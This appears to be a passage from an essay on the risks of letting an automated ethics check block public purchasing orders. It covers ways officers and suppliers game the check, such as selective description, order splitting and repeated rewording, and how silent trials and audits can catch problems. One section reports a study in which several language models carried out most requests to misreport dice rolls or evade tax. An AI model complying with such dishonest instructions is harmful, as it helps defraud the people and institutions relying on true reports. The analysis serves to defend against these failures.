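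Rewording is sometimes legitimate. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of activists who change words or use screenshots to get their posts past automated moderation. A supplier whose audited factory has changed its name may also need to rewrite its bid for the check to read it correctly. In the earlier example of 1,000 purchases, the check stopped 67 orders, of which 49 were acceptable, so a ban on rewording would mostly hurt suppliers who had done nothing wrong.

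### When altering the file pays

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts a file (+1) or rejects it (−1). Contestant sees the rule and may change his file from $x$ to $y$ at a cost of $c(x,y)$, so his payoff is

$$f(y) - c(x,y)$$

Going from rejected to accepted is worth 2 to the applicant, so he games the check only if he can make a losing file pass at a cost below 2. If he can, he makes the lowest-cost alteration that passes.

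Suppose the uniforms contract would bring the garment company a profit of €40,000. A fresh audit of its best factory, with the subcontractors left out of the bid, costs €3,000 and would get the order past the check. Moving the sewing to a factory with decent conditions costs €60,000. The company will pay for the audit. If the authority stops accepting such audits, the company will drop out, because moving the sewing would cost more than it would earn from the contract. To get better conditions from this supplier, the authority has to make faking them expensive and probably also pay more for its uniforms.

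The model leaves out honest improvement by assuming that an applicant's correct classification stays the same whatever the applicant changes. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) states this assumption explicitly.

Whoever sets the rule can respond to gaming by raising the threshold. Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books deserve places at a school, and a place is worth slightly more to parents than 50 books cost. If the school demands 150 books, families with 100 will buy another 50, but families with 90 won't think it worth buying 60. The school admits the right children, but deserving families have to buy books they don't want. Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of gaming works roughly like this, as an amount that depends on where a person ends up minus an amount that depends on where they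 started. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

A higher bar is also unfair if some people can game the check more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models two groups that differ in how easily they can game an assessment, and cites the industry that coaches American students for the SAT, a college admissions test. A large clothing company has staff dedicated to writing compliance files, whereas a workshop with twelve employees doesn't. A bar too high for the large company's files may also exclude the workshop, even if the workshop treats its machinists better.

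### Four ways to get the uniforms approved

Selective description is the easiest way to game a check. The officer truthfully writes "uniforms from an audited supplier" but doesn't mention that the audit covered only the main factory. According to Haugh's *‘Cadillac Compliance’ Breakdown*, Volkswagen's test-cheating software did the same thing automatically in more than eleven million cars.

Splitting an order works if the check looks at each purchase alone or ignores small ones. If the authority checks only garment orders above €50,000, the officer can turn an order for €240,000 into five for €48,000. EU procurement law already forbids splitting a contract to escape its thresholds unless there is an objective reason, and the check could detect this by adding up a year's purchases from each supplier. It is harder to catch an officer who buys cloth from one company and "tailoring services"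 from an agent who sends the cloth to the same machinists, because neither order looks worrying and the supplier totals won't connect them.

An officer who can choose between checks will be tempted to use the most lenient. *Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011) describes this problem among the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. The companies being rated paid the agencies, and the agency with a reputation for being the most lenient had the best chance of winning new clients. Vendors of ethics checks would face the same pressure if purchasing offices chose between them. Even with a single vendor, an officer could run the file through two models, if the system allows it, and submit the more favourable result. The authority can prevent much of this by having someone outside purchasing choose the check and by logging every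 run.

The last method is to resubmit. Suppose the order is unacceptable and each rewording has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A check that catches 90% of bad orders at the first attempt would catch only about 35% of them if people were willing to write ten versions of each.

The attempts are probably not fully independent, because every version describes the same order to the same model. If half of all bad orders contain something no rewording can hide, and the other half have a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, the average chance per attempt is still 10%, but ten attempts succeed for only about 45% of bad orders. On the other hand, the officer learns from each refusal, and she learns faster if the check explains its verdicts. If her chance starts at 10% and rises by five percentage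 points with every attempt, she has a 68% chance of success within five versions, compared with 41% if she learned nothing.

A human reviewer may also miss the change if it comes in small steps. Bazerman and Francesca Gino had participants act as auditors who decided whether to approve other people's estimates of the money in jars. The auditors earned a share of the money for approving an estimate, but risked a $5 fine if it proved exaggerated. Over 16 rounds, the estimates rose to the same suspicious level either gradually or suddenly. The auditors were twice as likely to approve the final estimates after a gradual rise. Version ten of the uniforms file will look much like version nine, so the head of purchasing should see it beside version one.

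Badly chosen targets encourage all of this. In the 1990s the retailer Sears gave its car mechanics a sales goal of $147 an hour, and they met it by overcharging and making unnecessary repairs. If the authority rewarded officers for getting orders approved first time, it would be rewarding well-written files. Longer forms may not help either. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel recount how some law firms tried to make billing honest by giving hundreds of activities their own codes. Lawyers then had to guess which code to use and how many minutes to record, and people tend to guess in their own favour.

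### Publishing the criteria

If the authority publishes its requirement that suppliers have been audited within the past twelve months, suppliers will know to arrange an audit, but a dishonest supplier could stage a sham one to pass the check. Keeping the requirement secret would leave honest suppliers guessing what they need, and would make it harder for anyone the check blocks to understand why.

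Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks, and that outsiders can often work out a rule by watching which applications succeed. A large supplier that bids fifty times a year will learn the rule sooner than a workshop that bids once. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good results, but they aim to find rules that work even when they are public.

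The harm from publishing a criterion depends on what it measures. "The employer, not the worker, pays the recruiter" is close to what matters morally, so a supplier that really meets it has improved its machinists' lives, whatever its motives. A suspiciously low price is only a clue, and suppliers who know that the authority checks for it can raise the price slightly and change nothing in the factory. The authority can therefore publish its norms and the facts it wants proved, while keeping private which clues prompt closer scrutiny and which orders it will inspect. Those clues alone are enough to justify questioning the supplier but not to justify a block.

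### Limits, inspections and penalties

Stricter limits on resubmission help more. With three attempts instead of ten, the officer's chance of passing the check in the simple example falls from 65% to 27%. But a strict limit also stops the company with the renamed factory from correcting a false block. A better rule would let anyone resubmit with a new fact, such as a certificate or a subcontractor's name, and keep the old verdict when only the wording has changed. Someone has to decide what counts as a new fact, and the log has to link submissions of the same order even when a colleague makes the later one.

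Random inspections are harder to dodge because a company's wording doesn't affect which factories the authority visits. They deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. The garment company gains €37,000 by staging an audit, which is its profit minus the €3,000 it spends. If the authority inspects one approved order in twenty, the penalty must exceed €740,000 (37,000 ÷ 0.05) to deter a company that thinks only about money. If inspectors miss half of what is wrong, the penalty must be twice as large. A fine that size is unrealistic for an order of uniforms, but losing all public contracts for several years might cost a large supplier as much.

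Penalties for false statements don't apply to an officer or supplier who leaves something out. The authority can partly fix this by requiring a signed sentence such as "this list names every site where anyone will work on the order", which is false if a subcontractor's site is missing. The penalty should apply only to statements the signer knew were false, or it will mainly punish small firms that filled in the form badly.

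### Facts from independent sources

Selective description and resubmission both work only when the check relies on the applicant's own account. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes replacing that account with facts that independent bodies have confirmed. He designed the scheme for AI agents that release software or prescribe drugs, but it would transfer to purchasing fairly easily.

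The officer would first declare the order she wants to place. A central system would give it a unique identifier and list the confirmations it needs. She would then ask an audit body to confirm that it had inspected each factory, and a company registry to confirm the factories' names and owners. Each body would cryptographically sign its answer, together with the identifier and an expiry date, so that nobody could alter the answer or reuse it for another order. The system would verify the signatures, apply a fixed rule to the facts, refuse the order if anything was missing, and record the result in a log that reveals tampering.

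This removes the advantage of rewording, because the rule doesn't depend on how the officer words her case. The same facts produce the same verdict however many times she tries. The requirements can also be public, since knowing that she needs an auditor's signature doesn't let her forge one.

The drawback is that the rule can use only facts that somebody can confirm. No registry records what the machinists owe their recruiters, so a body that interviews workers would have to confirm it. A language model that reads the whole bid might detect a hint of debt that no confirmation covers, but using one again would also let the applicant's wording affect the check again.

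Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. A signature proves only that the audit body made a statement, which may be false, and the Gujarat experiment showed how unreliable auditors can be when the plants they inspect choose and pay them. A factory may also hand the work to someone else the day after its audit, and expiry dates only shorten the time that an outdated audit remains valid. The scheme also doesn't stop anyone from breaking a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate, so the officer could still split the order. Collecting signatures takes time and money, which makes sense for a large garment contract but not for a box of pens. So far the scheme is a proof of concept, with no evidence from real purchasing.

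### When a duty acquires a price

People can also adapt without trying to fool anyone. The officer may have asked herself who would sew the uniforms before the check was introduced, but she may now ask whether the order will pass instead.

An experiment on pollution suggests how that could happen. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) found in two studies that people cooperated less under a weak system of inspections and fines than under none. *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* (Weber, Kopelman and Messick) describes the set-up. Participants played managers of a plant that emitted toxic gas. Scrubbers could clean the gas but were expensive to run, and the industry had promised to run them 80% of the time. Some participants read that nobody would inspect the plant, some that a breach carried a 5% risk of a $50,000 fine,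 and others that it carried a more than 50% risk of a $2 million fine.

The weak threat carries an average penalty of $2,500 (0.05 × 50,000), and the strong one more than $1 million. Most participants saw an ethical question and kept the promise when there were no inspections, but many saw a business decision when there were. Breaking the promise looked profitable at $2,500, while the strong threat made keeping it the better financial choice.

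The participants were imagining a factory, but real fines have had a similar effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, some of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals rose at those centres and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

A flag that the head of purchasing can clear with one click may work like the weak threat, since the officer can see that the matter is official but that ignoring it has little consequence. Nobody seems to have tested this with an ethics check, which stops orders instead of fining people. Sanctions don't always have this effect. In a dissertation experiment, *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, Sooy (2016) found more ethical awareness and compliance when sanctions assigned fault to managers. A notice that reads "you left out a subcontractor"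 may therefore do less damage than a fee for late paperwork.

Compliance may also depend on who delivers the verdict. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending* asked professionals about hypothetical cases and found that their views on fair procedure and legitimacy mattered only when managers dealt directly with regulators. If the same is true of purchasing, replacing a reviewer's phone call with an on-screen message could remove one reason people comply.

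Bazerman and Tenbrunsel advise managers to avoid "forcing" ethics through surveillance and sanctions, and to make staff aware of their biases instead. This advice goes further than the evidence, because strong sanctions did work in the pollution experiment. They also report that awareness of a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily reduce its effect. Their more modest suggestion, that staff ask what ethical implications a decision might have, would be easy to build in. The officer could write two sentences about the order's risks before she sees the check's verdict, although after a few months she might well paste in the same two sentences each time.

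### Cheating by delegation

If the officer asks a language model to draft the description, she can tell it to "write this so that it gets approved" without telling anyone to hide the subcontractors.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this kind of instruction with dice. Participants saw ten die rolls and, for each, earned the reported number in cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report for them by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train the program on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In the first study, all 597 participants used the method they were assigned. In the second, with 801 participants, those offered a program could decline it, and the percentages below cover only those who used it.

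| How participants reported | Share who were honest, in both studies |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through example data | about 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it explicitly. The size of the last drop may be partly due to the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who moved it one notch out of curiosity counted as a partial cheat. But the dial can't explain why honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, a result the researchers hadn't expected.

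In later studies, participants gave instructions in ordinary language. When they asked for outright cheating, human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests, although obeying paid better. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 95% in the dice task and about 60% in a tax evasion task. These models are now outdated, so the rates may not apply to the model the officer uses. An explicit ban on misreporting the dice, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' cheating more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An authority that gives its officers a drafting tool could add "never leave out a subcontractor that appears in the bid" to every request.

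People didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The dice task showed no reliable difference, and in the tax task they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human assistants to declare 85.0%. The danger comes more from vague instructions and software that carries them out. In a supplementary study, participants who could pick an assistant by its record preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is some evidence that officers would look for a lenient check, although choosing an assistant to report a die roll differs from choosing a check to judge a supplier.

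Observers may also be too forgiving of those who leave a harmful act to someone else. Bazerman and his colleagues told one group about a drug company that raised a pill's price from $3 to $9, and another about a company that sold the rights to a smaller firm, which charged $15. Of these two groups, the first judged its company more harshly. A third group read both stories and judged the second company to be less ethical. An auditor who reads only "the drafting tool prepared this description" may be too forgiving in the same way, and would judge better after seeing the officer's instruction alongside the original bid.

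### Losing practice at moral judgement

If the check works well for years, the officers may forget how to make ethical decisions without it. Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who developed it in 2015 from an older argument that automation made many machinists' and artisans' skills worthless, and that fewer people then acquired them. Vallor argues that moral skill also has to be cultivated, and that good judgement and character depend on it. If technology removes the chances to practise, people may never develop either.

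An experienced officer in the purchasing office has learned to be uneasy about a price that is too low for the hours of sewing involved, though automation bias can still lead her to accept the check's verdict. A new colleague who has only ever forwarded files to the check may never learn to notice such prices. This deskilling would leave the colleague without the judgement needed to question the verdict, so the power to override it would be of little use.

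Vallor doesn't think this loss of moral skill is inevitable, because technology can also build it. A check that repeatedly flags unnamed subcontractors, for example, might teach a newcomer to look for them. Charles Ess is more pessimistic and expects AI to erode people's chances to acquire and practise virtues by 2035, though this is a forecast rather than a research finding.

Some evidence suggests that people lose other skills this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have contributed to the drop, and spotting a growth is mostly a matter of perception. Comparable measurements of moral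 judgement are lacking, partly because it is hard to say what the right answers are.

An authority could collect some evidence of its own, at little cost, on whether its officers' judgement is getting worse. It could have them judge one order in twenty before seeing the check's result, then compare their judgements with what an inspector later finds at the factories. This would also keep the officers in practice.

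## What changes when a research tool is given power over decisions

Suppose a research team ran the authority's check on a thousand old orders from factories that inspectors had visited, and most of its verdicts matched the inspectors' findings. Letting the check block new orders would make its mistakes more serious. A wrong verdict in the research spoiled one data point and affected no supplier, but in use the same mistake could wrongly stop a purchase, or lead an officer who trusts the word "acceptable" to approve one that involves forced labour.

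Once verdicts have effects, the error rate the team measured may no longer be accurate, and the authority may have no way to tell. Demanding a lower error rate may therefore not be enough to deal with the higher stakes.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is about. A traffic app that predicts a clear road can send enough drivers there to jam it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces concern about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the cases it will later be used on. When that assumption fails, putting the model into use changes the mix of cases, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes.

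Suppliers can change a check's results by gaming it, but also by reacting honestly. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 orders were unacceptable and 27% of the check's blocks were correct. Suppose the threat of being blocked deters half of the bad suppliers and good ones take their place. With the same error rates, the check now stops 9 bad orders and about 50 good ones, so only 15% of its blocks are correct. The authority is better off, because one bad order gets through instead of two, but a blocked supplier is more likely to be innocent than the research suggested.

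A verdict can also help cause what it predicts. A garment company that loses its public contracts because a check predicted bad working conditions may cut wages to survive, and an inspector who visits a year later will then find bad conditions.

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the check as the cases change. Suppose the authority estimates every year what share of garment bids break its rule, and screens more strictly when the estimate is high. Without screening, 20% would break it. Every ten points in the estimate discourage enough bad bidders to lower the true share by five points:

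$$\text{true share} = 0.20 - 0.5 \times \text{estimate}$$

An estimate of 20% brings the share down to 10%. If the authority then adopts 10% as its estimate and relaxes, the share rises to 15%. It falls to 12.5% the year after and eventually settles at 13.3%, where the estimate matches the resulting share. *Performative Prediction* restates an old argument that such a self-consistent prediction exists whenever outcomes respond to predictions without sudden jumps.

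Updating the estimate doesn't always make it accurate. If each ten-point increase in the estimate lowered the share of bad bids by fifteen points, the authority would alternate between strict years with no bad bids and lax years in which 20% were bad. Accuracy also isn't quite the goal, because in the first version of the example, the share of bad bids was lowest in the year when the estimate was furthest from the truth.

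### Outcomes that a block hides

We can't tell whether a verdict was right without knowing how the case turned out. Researchers call the problem selective labels when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the standard example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for his trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem in medicine, long known as verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, often those who already look ill. If researchers evaluate a cheaper test on only those patients, it can seem better or worse than it is.

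In the example of 1,000 purchases, the check blocks 67 and passes 933, two of which are unacceptable. An authority that looked only at the purchases it had made would conclude that the check was right 99.8% of the time. The true figure is lower, at 94.9%, because nearly all the mistakes are among the blocked purchases.

The problem is milder in purchasing than in bail, because the machinists owe their recruiters money whether or not the authority buys anything, and an inspector could ask them. But a supplier that has lost the order has little reason to let an inspector in, and nobody can visit the subcontractors it would have used. Research ethics is closer to bail, because when a committee stops a trial, nobody finds out whether the participants would have been harmed.

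Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to members that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the records contain every relevant fact. For example, if the check in the uniforms case blocks every order that scores above 0.6, the authority has no completed orders in that range to give extra weight to.

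Their alternative is to use cases on which experts consistently agree. If every experienced officer would refuse to order from a factory that keeps its workers' passports, the authority can count such orders as unacceptable without placing any. This fills some of the gap, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the officers share.

The two problems make each other worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models them together in a setting where a decision-maker publishes a model, scores applicants, and sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Suppose the check blocks orders from one region because recruitment debts are common there, and the factories respond by paying the recruiters themselves. The authority keeps blocking orders, so it buys nothing from the region and never receives the evidence that would change the decision.

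### From old files to live orders

Testing a check on old files is the easiest way to begin, and it can quickly rule out a bad check. But the old files cover only purchases that an officer approved, so they omit the orders officers rejected. They are also complete by now, with the subcontractors' names and audit certificates included, while a live bid may lack these or arrive as a crooked scan.

Hospitals deal with this through silent trials. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running these trials in pathology, defines a silent trial as one in which a frozen AI system runs on live patients' data while clinicians can't see its predictions. If the system changed during the trial, the results would describe a mixture of versions. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries.

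Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, show why silent trials are worth running. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-back images from the original data, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the first silent trial, on 523 kidneys, it scored 0.50. It had marked every kidney as needing surgery, so a report that it caught 100% of the cases would have been true but misleading.

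The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model hardly helped. The main cause was the change in file format from processed JPEGs to PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the score rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. A purchasing check could fail in a similar way, for example by processing every scanned list of subcontractors as a blank field and returning "doubtful" for every order.

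The improved model still wasn't ready to make decisions alone. At the threshold the team chose, it flagged 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but also 46% of those that didn't. For the second trial's 711 kidneys, that means roughly 73 correct warnings and 293 false ones.

Hiding the predictions also prevented them from skewing the measure of the model's accuracy. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it. If the surgeons had seen the model's warnings, they might have operated more often on the kidneys it marked, which would have raised its measured accuracy without making the model any better.

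There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by its researchers found that hospitals vary hugely in how they conduct these trials and what they measure. An authority that reads "passed a silent trial" in a vendor's brochure should therefore ask what the vendor measured, on whose orders, and for how long.

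### How many orders a trial needs

Suppose a silent trial includes $n$ unacceptable orders and the check catches them all. This doesn't prove that it never misses one. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. The highest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the check catches all of 300 unacceptable orders, $m$ is 0.99%, so the authority can say with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than about 1% of unacceptable orders. But if only 2% of orders are unacceptable, it takes about 15,000 orders to find 300. An authority that places 1,000 orders a year would need fifteen years, and no model will stay in use that long. If the check misses one, the same claim requires 473 unacceptable orders, or nearly 24,000 orders in total.

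Somebody also has to establish which orders were unacceptable, including those the check passed, and for forced labour that means visiting factories. Fifteen authorities could pool a year's orders if they used the same model and the same value set. One authority could test only garment orders from high-risk regions, where a fifth might be unacceptable and 1,500 orders would be enough. The authority could also run the check on 300 old files already known to be bad, but those contain only the kinds of wrongdoing that people have already learned to spot.

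The false-block rate is much easier to measure than the catch rate because acceptable orders are plentiful. Suppose a one-year trial covers 980 acceptable orders and the check would have stopped 49 of them. That is a false-block rate of 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. In the same year the check might catch 18 of 20 unacceptable orders, which is compatible with a true catch rate between 68% and 99%.

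The power the authority wants to hand over determines which of these numbers it needs. If officers still examine every order and the check can only add blocks, it can't let through anything they would have stopped, unless relying on it makes them careless. If an "acceptable" result replaces the officer's review of the file, a very low miss rate becomes essential. An authority can therefore have enough evidence to let software block some orders many years before it has enough to let software approve orders that no officer has reviewed.

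### Letting people see the verdicts

A silent trial can't show what people will do with a system's verdicts, however long it runs. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, separates silent evaluation from studies that measure how a system's output changes doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes. A silent trial can detect a drift in accuracy, but automation bias and alert fatigue appear only when someone reads the output.

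| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Whether verdicts match known results on old files | How the check copes with live files and with orders like those officers turned away |
| Silent trial | Error rates on live orders, where someone establishes the facts | How officers and suppliers react |
| Advice | Whether officers decide better with the verdict than without it | What they do when they can't simply ignore it |
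| Flag | How long reviews take and how many wrong verdicts reviewers catch | How suppliers behave when a verdict can stop a sale |
| Block | How suppliers behave when it can | How the blocked orders would have turned out |

The advice step needs a comparison, because officers' decisions may improve for other reasons, such as a new manager. The authority could show the verdict for a random half of the orders and hide it for the rest, then send inspectors to factories from both halves. *AI as an intervention* treats such randomised trials as the way to learn whether a medical system helps patients, but acknowledges that they are expensive.

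The authority can introduce flags and blocks on a small scale first. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes limited rollouts where a language model's output directly influences users, with close monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. The authority might let its check block garment orders in one department for six months. It should write down beforehand which results would end the experiment, because by the fifth month someone's career may depend on its success.

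### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took a model called Smart Check through several of these steps and then dropped it. The model scored welfare applications to predict which ones deserved investigation, and people made the final decisions. It wasn't an ethics check, since it applied no moral norms. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run tests on the results.

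The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, so the data included outcomes only for people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, which is known as a selective-labels problem. More than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants.

In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions seldom do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city then reweighted the model's training data until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.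 According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy.

Most of this failed in the live pilot in 2023, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The excess flags probably came from a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, which the city could have raised. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias.

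Some of the difference between men and women may be chance. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the difference would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. The accounts also disagree about whether the model could be compared with caseworkers. According to Pulitzer Center's article, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

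In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Its manager had wanted another twelve months to refine the model. Either view is defensible, since stopping sent applicants back to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. Still, the trial served its purpose, because it produced a result that contradicted the city's earlier tests and someone with the power to stop the project acted on it.

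*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, describes Smart Check as "out of use". Yet the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still includes the old results, presenting the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

### What a block needs

A research team can start running a check on its own initiative, but a body must formally adopt the check before it can block decisions. That adoption should cover the value set, the software, the threshold and the kinds of order the check may stop. Permission to study the check shouldn't count as permission to use it. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check after years of development, in the month the pilot was due to begin, and one member felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

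The software in use also has to be the software that passed the tests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their language models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a version that customers can hold fixed, and none lets an outsider verify that the model answering requests is the one in the published evaluations. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times. The study relied on public disclosures, so a large customer may be able to negotiate more. An authority could also run a model with public weights on its own computers, where no vendor can replace it unnoticed, but would then have to maintain the system itself.

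Otherwise the authority can keep a private set of test files and run them every week. If an update changes 2% of verdicts at random, a set of 100 files has an 87% chance of including at least one that changes ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). Language models also vary between runs without an update, so the authority needs to know how much they usually vary before it treats a changed verdict as a warning. Refusing all updates wouldn't work, because vendors retire old models and suppliers find new ways around them. After an update, the check should be advisory until it passes the tests again.

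A blocked supplier needs an appeal with a deadline, because even a correct decision in January comes too late for winter uniforms. The rules must also specify what happens if the authority misses the deadline. If the block stands by default, a slow official can defeat a bid by doing nothing, but if the order goes through, an overworked office will end up buying from factories it had reason to avoid. Passing the case automatically to the deputy director avoids both problems, provided she has time for it.

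The log of overrides keeps people accountable, and it is also some of the best evidence the authority will get about its false blocks. When the deputy director releases a blocked order, the purchase goes ahead and inspectors can see how it turns out. The sample is skewed, since she releases the orders she believes in, but it's better than none. Nobody may bypass the tripwire that Amin and colleagues propose, so it would never produce this kind of evidence.

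To get an unbiased sample, the authority has to pick cases at random and have people review them without seeing the verdict. This is straightforward for blocks, and staff could review all 67 in the running example. Passes are harder, because re-examining 5% of the 933 passed orders would give staff only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two bad ones. They would do better to concentrate on risky purchases. In the example of high-risk garment orders, 20 of 780 passes were unacceptable, so visits to a random 78 would find about two.

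The authority also needs a rule for outages. Letting every order through while the check is down would allow an officer to avoid it by waiting for an outage, but holding every order could leave a hospital without gloves. The authority could let low-risk orders proceed and check them afterwards, and have a person review garment orders by hand, as long as it still employs people who know how to do so.

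The last requirement is a condition for withdrawing the check's power to block. If about 18% of garment blocks are wrong, as in the high-risk example, a random sample of 40 blocks should contain about seven false ones. Fourteen would be a reasonable trigger for making the check advisory again, because chance alone would seldom produce so many. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found that studies repeatedly call for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring a model, but found little evidence of how organisations do any of this. Purchasing offices will probably have to develop their own procedures.

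### What outside auditors can establish

Most of these requirements let the authority judge its own work, so an outsider should check some of it. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines an ethics-based audit as a structured process that assesses whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. An ethics check resembles such an audit, but here the auditors examine the check itself rather than the uniforms order.

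They distinguish three approaches, which an auditor can combine. A functionality audit looks at the rationale behind decisions, so the auditor would ask how the authority got from "no forced labour" to a twelve-month limit on labour audits. A code audit reviews the software, which is informative for if-then rules but much less so for a language model. An impact audit looks at effects, such as whether small workshops get blocked more often than large companies with equally good factories.

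Lighthouse Reports' work on Smart Check was close to an impact audit. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run and received only the totals. They found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city hadn't looked for. But the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

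An auditor can report a system's error rates accurately, but the institution using it has to decide which rate matters for fairness. The first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check was worse for non-Dutch applicants by one measure, wrongly flagging 17.7% of them and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. By another measure, its flags were less reliable for the Dutch, since 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged did not warrant investigation, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch. Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

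Mökander and colleagues accept this limit. Their kind of audit can use any coherent and justifiable set of principles, and it doesn't prescribe how people should act on the findings. An auditor could therefore confirm that the uniforms check faithfully applies the authority's definition of forced labour, even if that definition ignores recruitment debts.

Auditors also need access, which the authority may not be able to grant. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside evaluation. An authority that wants auditors to test its check should secure their right to do so before it signs the vendor's contract, while it can still refuse.
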